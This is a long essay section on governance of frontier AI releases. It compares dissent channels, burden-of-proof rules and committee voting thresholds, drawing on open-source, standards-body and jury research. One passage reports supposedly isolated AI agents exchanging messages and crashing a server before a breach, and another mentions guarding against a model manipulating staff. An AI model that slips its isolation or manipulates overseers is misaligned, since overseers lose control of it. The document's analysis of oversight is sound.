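Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) offers a fuller design in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which describes a hypothetical project in which the United States directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine how such a project could avoid disaster.

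Hastings-Woodhouse recommended dissent channels that have to resolve a disagreement rather than just report it to leaders. The proposal is based on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. A panel of three, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the objector's chain of command, would review each case, and the project's internal auditors could serve on it. The objector could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could appeal the decision. Both government employees and contractors could use the channel.

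A separate procedure covers emergencies. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run at once, through a single designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The objector might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

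The board would consist of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. At fixed checkpoints, including before any internal deployment, the developers would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority vote of the board to continue. Restarting training after a pause could also require a supermajority. The developers therefore could not proceed if too many board members had doubts, whereas under SB 53 a release goes ahead unless somebody acts to stop it.

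Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that staff might pause the project to sabotage it. Under one alternative, staff could only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly, but a fast-moving danger might cause harm before the review was finished. The proposal, which nobody has tried as a whole, sets a tight timetable for emergencies but no deadline for the ordinary dissent panel, so other objectors could still wait a long time.

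It also relies on there being only one project, since with only one, no rival company could gain by skipping the checkpoints. But a government that wants AGI before its adversaries is also under time pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse warned that fear of being overtaken could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive. Even board members independent of the project's managers might feel that pressure.

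### Can outsiders judge well enough, and in time?

The people who built a model generally understand it better than any director or official, and this is the usual complaint about outside review. But an outside judge needs only enough expertise to follow both sides' arguments and the right to order another test, because the objector has already found the problem and the developers have every reason to point out flaws in the objection. Christiano's appointment gives OpenAI's committee more of that expertise.

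Delay is a more serious cost. Suppose a two-week outside review costs $1 million a day, or $14 million in all. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the objection is correct, in which case the release would cause $1 billion of damage. The expected loss from releasing the model is then $50 million. The review is worth its cost if the outsiders would recognise at least 28% of correct objections, leaving aside any safe models they wrongly hold back. Reviewers could be much less expert than the company's staff and still manage that. But the calculation assumes that the release waits for the review, since otherwise much of the damage may be done before the reviewers answer.

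Escalation need not take two weeks in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US government system for urgent intelligence messages that, in its first year, cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Delivering a warning is easier than judging it, so the proposal has staff stop first and senior people judge afterwards. For an ordinary launch, a company could restrict the model to a few vetted users while the outsiders considered the case, unless the objection was about those users.

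Companies also worry that outside review will expose trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Sensitive information was at issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three then published an open letter to the board, the safety committee and others, calling for protection of open discussion of safety concerns and of the ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right.

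Whatever the facts of that case, a clear route for objections would reduce the risk of leaks. Employees who know whom they may tell, and what they may show them, have less reason to write to the public or to guess which details are safe to share. A small panel bound by confidentiality can also examine material that could never go in an open letter. SB 53 provides part of such a route by protecting certain disclosures to officials, but the officials have no duty to rule on what they receive.

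Directors also get most of their information from the managers they oversee, which limits what they can catch. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company's own board regularly receives, and to anything else the board is given on safety, but this right does not help him if managers do not tell the board. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, over which California has since sued OpenAI, shows how much can happen at lower levels. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard about any of this before the breach.

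The committee can demand reports from management, but it has to know what to ask for. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Under the agreement with California, the company must give the nonprofit the employees and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could therefore seek a few engineers who answer only to it and receive unresolved objections directly from staff. If it still has no such engineers, the nonprofit's directors share the blame with management. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which suggests that supervising releases may not be a high priority for the nonprofit.

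## Which objections must be answered, and who must prove what

Anyone who handles safety objections, from a chief executive to an outside panel, needs a rule for deciding which ones they must answer and which they may simply note. AI developers have published little on this, but software projects, standards bodies and some self-managing companies have written such rules.

Suppose an AI company wants to offer a new model to all its customers, and three employees object. An engineer reports that a filter meant to stop dangerous biological questions missed 30 out of 500 in a test, when the release plan allowed five. A tester has no bad result to report but complains that the company stopped its biosecurity tests after four of the ten planned days. A virologist has read many of the model's conversations and is uneasy about how well it corrects laboratory mistakes, but has no data on whether this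 would help an amateur.

### Five rules applied to the same objections

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source software projects, lets any qualified voter veto a code change, but "a veto without a justification is invalid and has no weight". The voter must give a technical reason why the change is bad, for example that it opens a security hole. An objection based on the failed test meets this standard, but on a strict reading one based on the shortened test does not, because four days of good results are no evidence that anything is wrong. The virologist's objection fits Apache's −0.5 vote, which is for people who dislike an idea but can't find a rational justification for the feeling, and which doesn't block a change.

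Apache's veto also applies only while people are still changing the code. When a project votes on whether to publish a finished package, "releases may not be vetoed". The package needs at least three votes in favour, and more for than against. Projects generally cancel the vote if someone finds a serious problem, but the release manager usually makes the final decision.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, expects more from the people who want to proceed. It makes decisions by "rough consensus". Resnick (2014) writes in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that a group reaches this when "all issues are addressed, but not necessarily accommodated". The group may reject an objection after considering it but may not ignore it, however large the majority. In one of Resnick's examples, a few engineers warn that a protocol will congest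 the network, nobody replies, and 100 people then declare the document ready. The group does not have rough consensus, because the warning is still unanswered. Resnick was explaining principles, not changing the IETF's rules, and complained that many groups had drifted into voting.

Under this rule the product team would have to answer both the engineer and the tester. It could still launch the model if it gave good reasons to think the six missing days would have added little. The virologist would have to name a technical problem the group could address, such as "It notices when a sample is contaminated", rather than just report a feeling.

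TC39, the committee that maintains the standard for the JavaScript programming language, moves proposals through a series of stages. Members can withhold consent if a proposal lacks a property they consider necessary, but that demand must be "supported by a rationale". Stages also have entry conditions, one of which is sufficient testing. If the company's release plan had a similar condition, a model whose tests stopped on day four would not qualify, and the tester would not have to show harm. The committee can also approve a proposal on condition that someone settles a specific, well-understood point within a limited time.

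The virologist might get more time from TC39 if the discussion raised something new, but would have to tell the proposers how to help, perhaps by going through some conversations together. Members have fewer grounds for objecting late in the process. They can withhold final approval from a proposal that meets the criteria only by citing experience of implementing it, or a problem or information that the committee has not already discussed. If consensus fails, the committee must record why.

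In sociocracy, a method of running organisations, a proposal passes when nobody has a reasoned objection to it. Sociocracy For All's *Integrating objections in sociocracy* sets a fairly low bar for objectors, who need "reasons to assume" that the decision will harm the group's ability to achieve its aim. Sociocracy 3.0's *Objections* distinguishes objections, which stop a proposal, from concerns, which do not. A concern is an assumption that its holder can't yet back with enough reasoning or evidence to convince the people considering it. The virologist's unease would probably count as a concern, but it might still lead the group to review the launch sooner or watch for particular kinds of misuse.

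The tester would do better under Sociocracy 3.0's *test arguments qualify as objections*, which recommends restating an objection around the uncertainty when a group lacks the data to settle a claim. If the restated objection qualifies, the group can amend the proposal to include a way of establishing the facts. For the tester, that would mean finishing the tests before the launch.

Holacracy, a system that organises companies around defined roles, has the longest list of conditions. An objector must argue that the proposal would reduce the group's capacity to do its work, that it would limit a role the objector represents, and that the harm would not occur without the proposal. They must also argue that the harm would necessarily follow, or that it might become significant before the group could adapt.

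This is less strict than it looks, because the facilitator who runs the process may check only whether the objector has given a logical argument for each condition, not whether the argument is accurate. A virologist responsible for biosecurity could therefore object without data, by arguing that the model might help someone make a pathogen before the company could react. Holacracy's *Raising Valid Objections* confirms that an objection is not invalid just because it anticipates a problem. But an accountant who noticed the failed filter test might have no standing to object, unless the launch would break a rule in the organisation's constitution.

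Holacracy also requires objectors to look for an amendment that would solve the problem, much as N Street Cohousing does with anyone who blocks a proposal. If the facilitator thinks an objector is not trying in good faith, the objection lapses. This is awkward for a virologist who sincerely believes that nobody yet knows how to make the model safe, and who may therefore have no amendment to offer.

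| Rule | Failed test | Test cut short | Expert's unease without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache's veto on code | Stops the change | Has no weight on a strict reading | Counts as −0.5 and stops nothing |
| IETF | Needs a reasoned answer | Needs a reasoned answer | Needs an answer only if the expert gives a technical reason |
| TC39 | Stops the proposal | Stops it if the stage requires the test | May earn more time |
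| Sociocracy 3.0 | Stops the proposal until the group resolves it | Can add the missing test to the plan | Counts as a concern and stops nothing |
| Holacracy | Stops the proposal if it affects the objector's role | Stops it if harm could come before the group can adapt | Stops it if the expert argues each condition logically |

Only Apache's rule would clearly dismiss an objection to the shortened test. That rule suits programming, because a programmer who suspects a flaw can usually read the code and write a test that exposes it. An employee of an AI company can't run six more days of biosecurity tests without the company's computers. If the company required proof of harm, the objector would lack the evidence because the team had cut the test short.

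### Who decides when an answer is good enough

Under Apache's general rule, the objector decides whether a veto stands, because only the person who cast it can withdraw it. Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures*, the rules of one project, let the chair declare a veto invalid if the reason for it is invalid. Sociocracy 3.0 lets the whole group decide whether an objection stands. Anyone can dispute an objection, anyone else can dispute that argument in turn, and the facilitator follows the chain until it reaches an argument that nobody rejects. A group that includes several members of the product team may never reach such an argument.

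The IETF relies on the chair of each working group to judge objections. The chair must understand the purpose of the work, can consult experts, and must give the objector a reasoned explanation. The chair can't dismiss an objection just by counting the people who think it invalid. Resnick also warns chairs about objections that disappear without an answer. Sometimes an objector gives up from exhaustion, or two people agree to stop criticising each other's proposals, which leaves the problems in both unresolved. The chair is supposed to pursue these problems even if nobody wants to discuss them any more. An objector who thinks the chair has judged wrongly can appeal.

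The Rust language's design team debated this question in 2026 before adopting its rule that it takes two members to block the resolution of a concern. Suppose a member raises a concern, colleagues write a resolution, and the member thinks they have missed the point. If that member alone can block the resolution as well as the original decision, which the team called "recursive blocking", one person can hold up the team indefinitely. If not, the team can declare the concern resolved while the member who raised it insists that it isn't.

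Under the Rust lang team's rules, an objector who can't find a second member to support a block can request a meeting, write a paper explaining why the resolution is wrong, and then ask for support again. A colleague may second the block just because they are unsure and prefer a more conservative path. The rules also advise members to think carefully before refusing to second if the team could put off the choice. An AI company can often do this by giving access to a few vetted users, since it can widen access later.

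The two-member rule is reasonable for a team whose members all know the language well. Someone who has had a full hearing and persuaded none of them is probably wrong. But on a release committee made up mostly of software engineers, a virologist might fail to find a second because nobody else can follow the argument. The company could avoid this by letting an outside biologist second the objection.

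The objector needs a chance to reply to the answer, no matter who judges it. The first principle in the Rust language team's *Decision making* is "No new rationale", which means the team decides only after it has presented its reasoning publicly and the people with a stake in the decision have had a chance to argue against it. A similar rule at an AI company would prevent an executive from rejecting an objection for reasons the objector first heard on launch day.

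### The burden of proof

The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence does not settle the question. This would decide the case of the shortened test. Suppose reviewers start with a 5% chance that the model is too dangerous. Ten days of tests would expose 90% of dangerous models, the first four days would expose only 40%, and safe models always pass. A model that passes the first four days still has about a 3.1% chance of being too dangerous, and one that passes all ten has about a 0.5% chance. If the company considers releasing a dangerous model 50 times as bad as blocking a safe one, it should release the model only when that chance is below about 2%, so it should finish the tests. But if the tester has to prove that the model is dangerous, the tester will lose, because after four days the model is almost 97% likely to be safe.

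Everyday language can obscure who has the burden of proof. A reviewer of proposed changes to TC39's rules objected to the word "block" because it implied that proposals normally advance, when "the default is in fact that nothing advances". On that view, the proposer has to persuade members to consent, and members who withhold consent don't have to justify stopping anything.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is the best-known case in which the burden of proof moved to the objectors. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, held a teleconference with NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's sections, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal properly. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing. On the coldest previous launch, with the joints at about 53°F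 (12°C), more hot gas had leaked past the seals than on any other flight. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least that warm.

NASA's managers challenged the evidence because gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and the engineers could not calculate how much worse the cold would make the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, where Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers changed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

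Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that Thiokol had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when normally the contractor had to show that it was safe. Lund similarly said that Thiokol had tried to prove that the booster would fail and could not.

The data supported the engineers more strongly than anyone realised that night, because the discussion had focused on flights with damaged seals. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones was less than one in 200. The engineers could have made this comparison with another day, which they would have had if NASA had kept the burden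 of proof on those who wanted to launch.

Challenger is only one case, and people remember it because the objectors were right, while launches that engineers delayed needlessly don't get public inquiries. The case also involved a physical part with 24 flights of history, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier one had. Ziosi and colleagues describe "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI, and consider methods for anticipating its misuse immature. An employee who has to prove that a model is dangerous may therefore need methods that do not yet exist. But a company can't prove that a model is safe either, and it would never release anything if it had to. The burden on the company has to be one it can meet, such as completing the tests it planned and explaining every failure.

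### How a safety case helps an objector

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give evidence for each claim in the argument for release. An objector can point to an unsupported claim without showing that an accident would follow.

For the model with the shortened test, the case might rest on two claims. The first, based on the ten-day test, is that the model gives an untrained person little help with dangerous laboratory work. The second, based on the filter test, is that the filter stops nearly all the requests that would still be dangerous. The engineer's result contradicts the second claim, and the tester can show that the first is based on a test that nobody finished.

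The virologist can question whether even a finished test would support that claim. A test of how accurately the model answers biology questions might reveal little about how well it helps an amateur who keeps making mistakes. The company could check this by watching amateurs use the model on a harmless experiment. Because the argument is written down, the virologist can turn unease into a question that the company can investigate.

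Sociocracy 3.0 recommends a similar exercise for objections. The group lists an argument's premises above its conclusion, marks those that everyone accepts, adds any hidden ones, and removes those that turn out to be wrong. An AI company could do this with the disputed part of a safety case, which would give it a record of exactly where the two sides disagreed.

One weakness of safety cases, from an objector's point of view, is that they leave out any danger the developer hasn't considered. A safety case should therefore include a claim that the developer has looked for all the serious routes to harm, and an explanation of how it searched, so that an objector can dispute that claim too.

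The other weakness is that the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so the case puts the burden of proof on the developer only if somebody is willing to reject a bad one. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise.

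### Strict tests against loose ones

A strict test for which objections must be answered protects colleagues' time. If anyone could stop a release just by expressing doubt, people could do so to settle unrelated disputes, and reviewers might stop taking objections seriously.

A rule that requires objectors to prove harm can miss early warnings, which often come before the data. Experts may notice that something is wrong before they can explain it, and a company that waits for their explanation may get it too late. The rule also gives a product team less reason to investigate, since objectors can't cite results that nobody has produced. OpenAI's safety testers reportedly wanted more time on GPT-4o in 2024, but they would have had little evidence to offer if the company had required such proof.

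How much weight an expert's unease deserves depends on how often that expert is uneasy about safe models. Suppose the model passes all ten days of tests, which leaves a 0.5% chance that it is too dangerous. If the virologist would be uneasy about 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the unease raises the chance to about 3.1%, which is above the 2% limit and the same as if the company had stopped the tests after four days. If the virologist would be uneasy about half of all safe models, the chance rises only to about 0.6%, and the company should go ahead with the release. Few companies will have seen enough dangerous models to estimate how often an expert is uneasy about them, but they can easily record how often each expert objects.

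A company can set different standards for answering an objection and for delaying a release. It could require a written answer to any objection that comes with a reason, as the IETF's principles do, but allow a long delay only when an objection identifies a failed or missing test. If an expert is uneasy but has no data, the company might delay the release for a few days and run a small experiment that the expert helps to design. If the expert can't think of any result that would change their mind, the company could record the doubt and monitor the release more closely.

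The standard should also depend on what the company can undo. Sociocracy 3.0 aims for decisions that are "good enough for now and safe enough to try", which makes sense for a trial with 50 users that the company can end the same afternoon. It makes much less sense for publishing a model's weights. Holacracy's test, whether significant harm could occur before the group can adapt, distinguishes the two cases well. The virologist's unease should count for far more when the decision is whether to publish weights.

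## What voting thresholds do to errors and to deliberation

The number of votes a release committee requires to approve a model affects how often it releases dangerous models and how often it holds back safe ones. It also affects deliberation before the vote, because a majority that is already large enough can stop listening to the other members. The effect on errors can be estimated roughly with probability theory, while the best evidence about deliberation comes from juries.

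### Nine independent reviewers

Suppose nine reviewers judge a model independently. Each objects to a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and to a safe one with probability 0.1, and approves otherwise. If *a* is the chance that one reviewer approves, the chance that exactly *j* of the nine approve is

C(9, *j*) × *a*^*j* × (1 − *a*)^(9 − *j*)

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of nine. The chance of a release is the sum of these terms from the required number of approvals up to nine. For a dangerous model, *a* is 0.4. If a release needs seven approvals, the terms for seven, eight and nine are 2.12%, 0.35% and 0.03%, so the committee releases 2.5% of dangerous models.

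| Approvals needed | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Best rule if a false release is this many times as bad as a false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine (one objection blocks) | 0.03% | 61% | Over 2,080 |
| Eight | 0.4% | 23% | 154 to 2,080 |
| Seven | 2.5% | 5.3% | 11 to 154 |
| Six | 9.9% | 0.8% | 0.8 to 11 |
| Five | 27% | 0.09% | 0.06 to 0.8 |

The last column assumes that 5% of the models that reach the committee are dangerous. As before, *R* is the loss from a false release and *B* is the loss from a false block. The expected loss under a rule is 0.05*R* times the share of dangerous models released, plus 0.95*B* times the share of safe models blocked. Requiring seven approvals instead of six blocks another 7.4% of dangerous models and another 4.5% of safe ones, which lowers the expected loss if *R* is more than about 11 times *B*. Requiring nine instead of eight blocks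 only another 0.35% of dangerous models, but another 39% of safe ones.

A company that considers a false release 50 times as bad as a false block should therefore require approval from seven of the nine reviewers. At a ratio of 5 it should require six, and a reviewer who weighs the errors at 500 to 1 would want eight. The right threshold also depends on what share of the models reaching the committee are dangerous. If one in five were dangerous, a company with a ratio of 50 should require eight approvals. Letting any one reviewer block a release makes sense only at extreme ratios, which might apply to publishing a model's weights but are unlikely to apply to a small hosted trial.

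The vote count also shows whether an approval was comfortable or marginal, which a board cannot tell from a pass or fail result alone. With these reviewers, each objection multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 6, and each approval divides them by 2.25, so one objection slightly outweighs two approvals. Starting from a 5% chance of danger, 7 approvals and 2 objections leave a 0.6% chance, while 6 approvals and 3 objections leave 8%. The limit of about 2% for a ratio of 50 lies between these. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a similar example. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

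The effect of a voting rule can also change as the committee grows. If two thirds must approve a release, a committee of three releases 35% of dangerous models, a committee of nine releases 9.9% and a committee of thirty releases 0.3%. But if one objection blocks a release, a committee of three holds back 27% of safe models and a committee of thirty holds back 96%. A company that adds reviewers should therefore recalculate the threshold.

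### When reviewers share the same evidence

The benefit of adding reviewers depends on their making mistakes independently, but at an AI company they mostly read the same test report. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argued that this problem affects many expert panels and arguably every courtroom. Jurors respond to the same evidence, so adding jurors does not help if that evidence is misleading.

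Suppose the company's tests find nothing wrong with one dangerous model in five, and reviewers object to such a model 10% of the time, as often as they object to a safe one. If they object to other dangerous models 72.5% of the time, each reviewer still objects to 60% of dangerous models overall, as before. But the committee is much worse at blocking dangerous models, and it blocks no more safe models than before.

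| Approvals needed | Dangerous models released, independent reviewers | Dangerous models released, shared test report |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | 0.03% | 7.7% |
| Eight | 0.4% | 16% |
| Seven | 2.5% | 19% |
| Six | 9.9% | 21% |
| Five | 27% | 26% |

Raising the threshold from five approvals to seven used to prevent nine tenths of false releases but now prevents about a quarter. Better tests would prevent more of them than the higher threshold does. If tests missed only one dangerous model in 20, the seven-approval rule would release 5% of dangerous models instead of 19%, without blocking any more safe ones.

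*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for converting correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If *n* members vote and *γ* is the correlation between any two votes, the share voting each way varies about as much as it would with *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand members are equivalent to only about ten independent voters. In the shared-report example, the correlation for dangerous models is about 0.26, so the nine reviewers are equivalent to roughly three. The formula is only a guide, because committees with the same pairwise correlation can differ greatly in accuracy, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. That paper also describes a 1992 result by Ladha that groups whose errors tend to offset each other can improve a majority's accuracy even if some voters know little. A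 company might therefore gain more from one reviewer who ran separate tests than from three more readers of the same report.

Adding AI models as reviewers does not remove the difficulty. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that are each right 80% of the time. At the correlations found between most pairs of open-weight models from different families, a majority vote would still have between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate, even with infinitely many agents.

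Shared evidence also makes unanimous approval less reassuring. In the example, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1% after a vote of either 9 to 0 or 7 to 2, because both usually mean that the test report was clean. If reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated for bad proposals than for good ones, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*.

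*When Consensus Acquits* reaches a related conclusion about courts whose judges someone may have bribed or intimidated. The best rule in its model convicts when there is a little dissent but acquits when the vote to convict is unanimous, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, did. If a company's chief executive chose all nine members of its committee, an outside check on some unanimous approvals would be reasonable, though the company need not block every AI model that the committee unanimously approves.

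### When one reviewer knows most

Equal votes work badly when one member has nearly all the relevant knowledge. Suppose a virologist on a nine-member committee would object to 90% of models that are dangerous because of their biological abilities, and to 5% of safe ones. The other eight members cannot tell the difference and object to 10% of each. The committee would let through 83% of the dangerous models if release required seven approvals and 97% if it required six, compared with 10% if the virologist decided alone.

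One remedy is to require approval from the virologist and six of the other eight members. The committee would then release 9.6% of the dangerous models and block 8.6% of the safe ones. Returning to unanimity would reduce the share of dangerous models released to 4.3%, but the eight uninformed members would raise so many needless objections that the committee would block 59% of the safe models.

A company can reserve a vote for a specialist only if it knows beforehand who the specialist is. It could assign these votes by subject, so that the biosecurity lead must approve any model with advanced biological abilities. But someone without a reserved vote may be the first to notice a danger that nobody expected.

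The other remedy, which the calculation ignores, is for the specialist to explain the evidence to everyone else. In CoMSES Net's *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, a computer model of deliberation, jurors hold different reasons for and against a verdict and share them before deciding. If one subgroup has particularly strong evidence, the jury may need that subgroup's participation to reach the right answer. The virologist doesn't need a special vote if the other members can follow the argument and have a reason to listen to it.

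### Reviewers who vote against their own evidence

The calculations so far assume that each reviewer votes honestly, but under a unanimity rule a reviewer may have a good reason not to. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed how this could happen on a jury. If a conviction has to be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when everyone else votes to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that so many guilty votes outweigh them, and vote to convict too. If several jurors do the same, they can convict an innocent defendant despite their private doubts.

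A reviewer who has seen a worrying test result could reason in the same way. An objection changes the outcome only if the other eight reviewers approve, and if those eight have voted honestly, the chance that the model is dangerous is only about 0.05%, so it seems right to approve. But if all nine reviewers reasoned this way, their approvals would carry no information, and the committee would release every model.

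With the earlier probabilities, if everyone considers a false release 50 times as bad as a false block, reviewers who have seen a worrying result object about 55% of the time and approve the rest of the time. At that rate, no reviewer would gain by voting differently. The committee releases 2.7% of dangerous models, about 100 times as many as under honest voting, and still blocks 40% of safe ones. The seven-approval rule releases 2.5% of dangerous models and blocks 5.3% of safe ones, and it gives no reviewer a reason to vote against the evidence.

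Adding reviewers does not help. Under unanimity, a committee of five strategic voters would release 2.0% of dangerous models, and a committee of 30 would release 3.4%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant could rise with jury size. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls a version of this result the "Jury Paradox", because people normally raise the voting hurdle to guard against the more serious error.

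*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the argument in a laboratory. Participants received private information about which of two states was true, then voted in groups of three or six under majority or unanimity rules. Some groups could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory of strategic voting predicted. But the groups reached fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's main warning that unanimity would produce more.

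The argument may also fit releases poorly because its basic model has jurors who cannot talk to each other and treats a failure to agree as an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) found that unanimity performs much better once jurors can communicate or a split jury leads to a mistrial. A blocked release is more like a mistrial than an acquittal, because the company can change the plan or run another test and then vote again. A reviewer can also show colleagues the worrying result instead of guessing what their votes mean.

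The argument still describes a real temptation. A reviewer who sees eight confident colleagues may assume that they know something reassuring, when they may each be making the same assumption. If so, written reasons would show that nobody had checked the point in dispute. Giving everyone a veto won't necessarily get reviewers to discuss their reasons. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as later saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

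### What juries do when a majority is enough

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington described the best-known experiment on voting rules and discussion in their 1983 book *Inside the Jury*. They recruited people called for jury service in three Massachusetts counties and formed 69 juries of 12. Every jury watched the same filmed re-enactment of a real murder trial. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the juries to each of three rules for reaching a verdict: a unanimous vote, at least ten votes, or at least eight. Saltzburg (1985) gives the results in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, a review of the book.

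| Votes needed | Average deliberation | Average number of holdouts when the jury reached a verdict | First-degree murder verdicts | Hung juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 138 minutes | 0 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 23 |
| 10 of 12 | 103 minutes | 1.6 | 5 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| 8 of 12 | 75 minutes | 2.9 | 1 of 23 | 1 of 23 |

When juries did not have to be unanimous, members of small factions were less likely to speak and large factions attracted new members faster. These juries also tended to vote sooner and were slightly more likely to organise the discussion around verdicts, with each side arguing its case. Juries that had to be unanimous more often reviewed the evidence together before discussing verdicts.

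It is less certain that unanimity led to better verdicts. In each of the three groups, 13 of the 23 juries chose second-degree murder. The researchers considered first-degree murder clearly excessive and pointed out that only juries without a unanimity rule had chosen it. But by chance, the ten-vote juries had started with more members who favoured it. Among juries with at least four such members, four of the ten under the ten-vote rule chose first-degree murder, compared with none of the five under unanimity. If the rule made no difference, all four of these verdicts would still come from ten-vote juries about 15% of the time. Saltzburg also thought a reasonable jury could have returned any of the available verdicts, including not guilty.

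Saltzburg also had doubts about the discussions. Most of the jurors had served before and probably knew that unanimity was normal, so those with a lower threshold may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to stop once they had enough votes, and nobody told them otherwise. Saltzburg proposed telling such juries that their work does not end when they reach the required number, and that the majority must still consider the minority's views carefully. A release committee could easily adopt this instruction, though the experiment can't show whether it works.

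Later research supports the effect on discussion more firmly than the effect on verdicts. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 11 studies and found that juries without a unanimity requirement usually finish sooner, hang less often and tend to stop deliberating when they have enough votes. Devine and colleagues called the effects "small but real" and suspected that they appear mainly when the evidence is fairly balanced. The evidence in disputed releases is likely to be balanced in this way.

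Real juries offer a check on the simulations. Between 1998 and 2001, the Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film 50 civil juries. Each jury had eight members and needed six votes for a verdict. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) found that most had serious debates. Thirty-three juries were unanimous on every claim, 16 outvoted at least one member, and one could not reach a verdict. Some juries kept trying to persuade a colleague whose vote they did not need, and one applauded when the last member agreed.

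Others used the rule to end the argument. On one jury, a member thought the plaintiff was entirely responsible for an accident, and the foreperson asked a court official whether that juror still had to stay. The official said yes, and the foreperson told the juror, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you". The juror spoke only occasionally after that. On another jury, two members began to see merit in a holdout's argument for a modest award, but a third replied that they were already signing the verdict.

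Diamond and colleagues found that the holdouts spoke as much as other jurors on average, and that none of them based their position on a mistake about the evidence or the law. In one case, two holdouts with technical experience disagreed with the majority about what had caused a mechanical failure. In another, the lone holdout was the one who had correctly understood the judge's instructions, but discussion of the point ended once the majority had enough votes. The judges also recorded how they would have decided, and they agreed with the holdouts in six of the 14 split cases where the researchers could make the comparison.

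Jurors also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how thoroughly their jury had considered everyone's views. Holdouts gave an average of 4.9, members of the majorities that outvoted them 5.8, and members of unanimous juries 6.2. Disappointment at losing could explain the holdouts' low ratings, but not why the winners also gave lower ratings than members of unanimous juries. Still, all 50 juries had the same voting rule, so the ratings cannot show what a different rule would have done. Cases that ended in a split may also have been harder, although the jurors did not rate them as closer.

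Unanimity causes far fewer deadlocks on juries than the calculation for independent reviewers suggests. Diamond and colleagues report that only 0.8% of federal civil juries hung between 1980 and 1997, although one juror could prevent a verdict. Jurors can change their minds during discussion, which the binomial model does not allow. Some give in without being persuaded. *A Jury of One*, which uses a survey of about 3,500 jurors in four large American courts, found that more than a third would privately have voted against their jury's decision. A unanimous vote can therefore hide disagreement and leave a danger unresolved.

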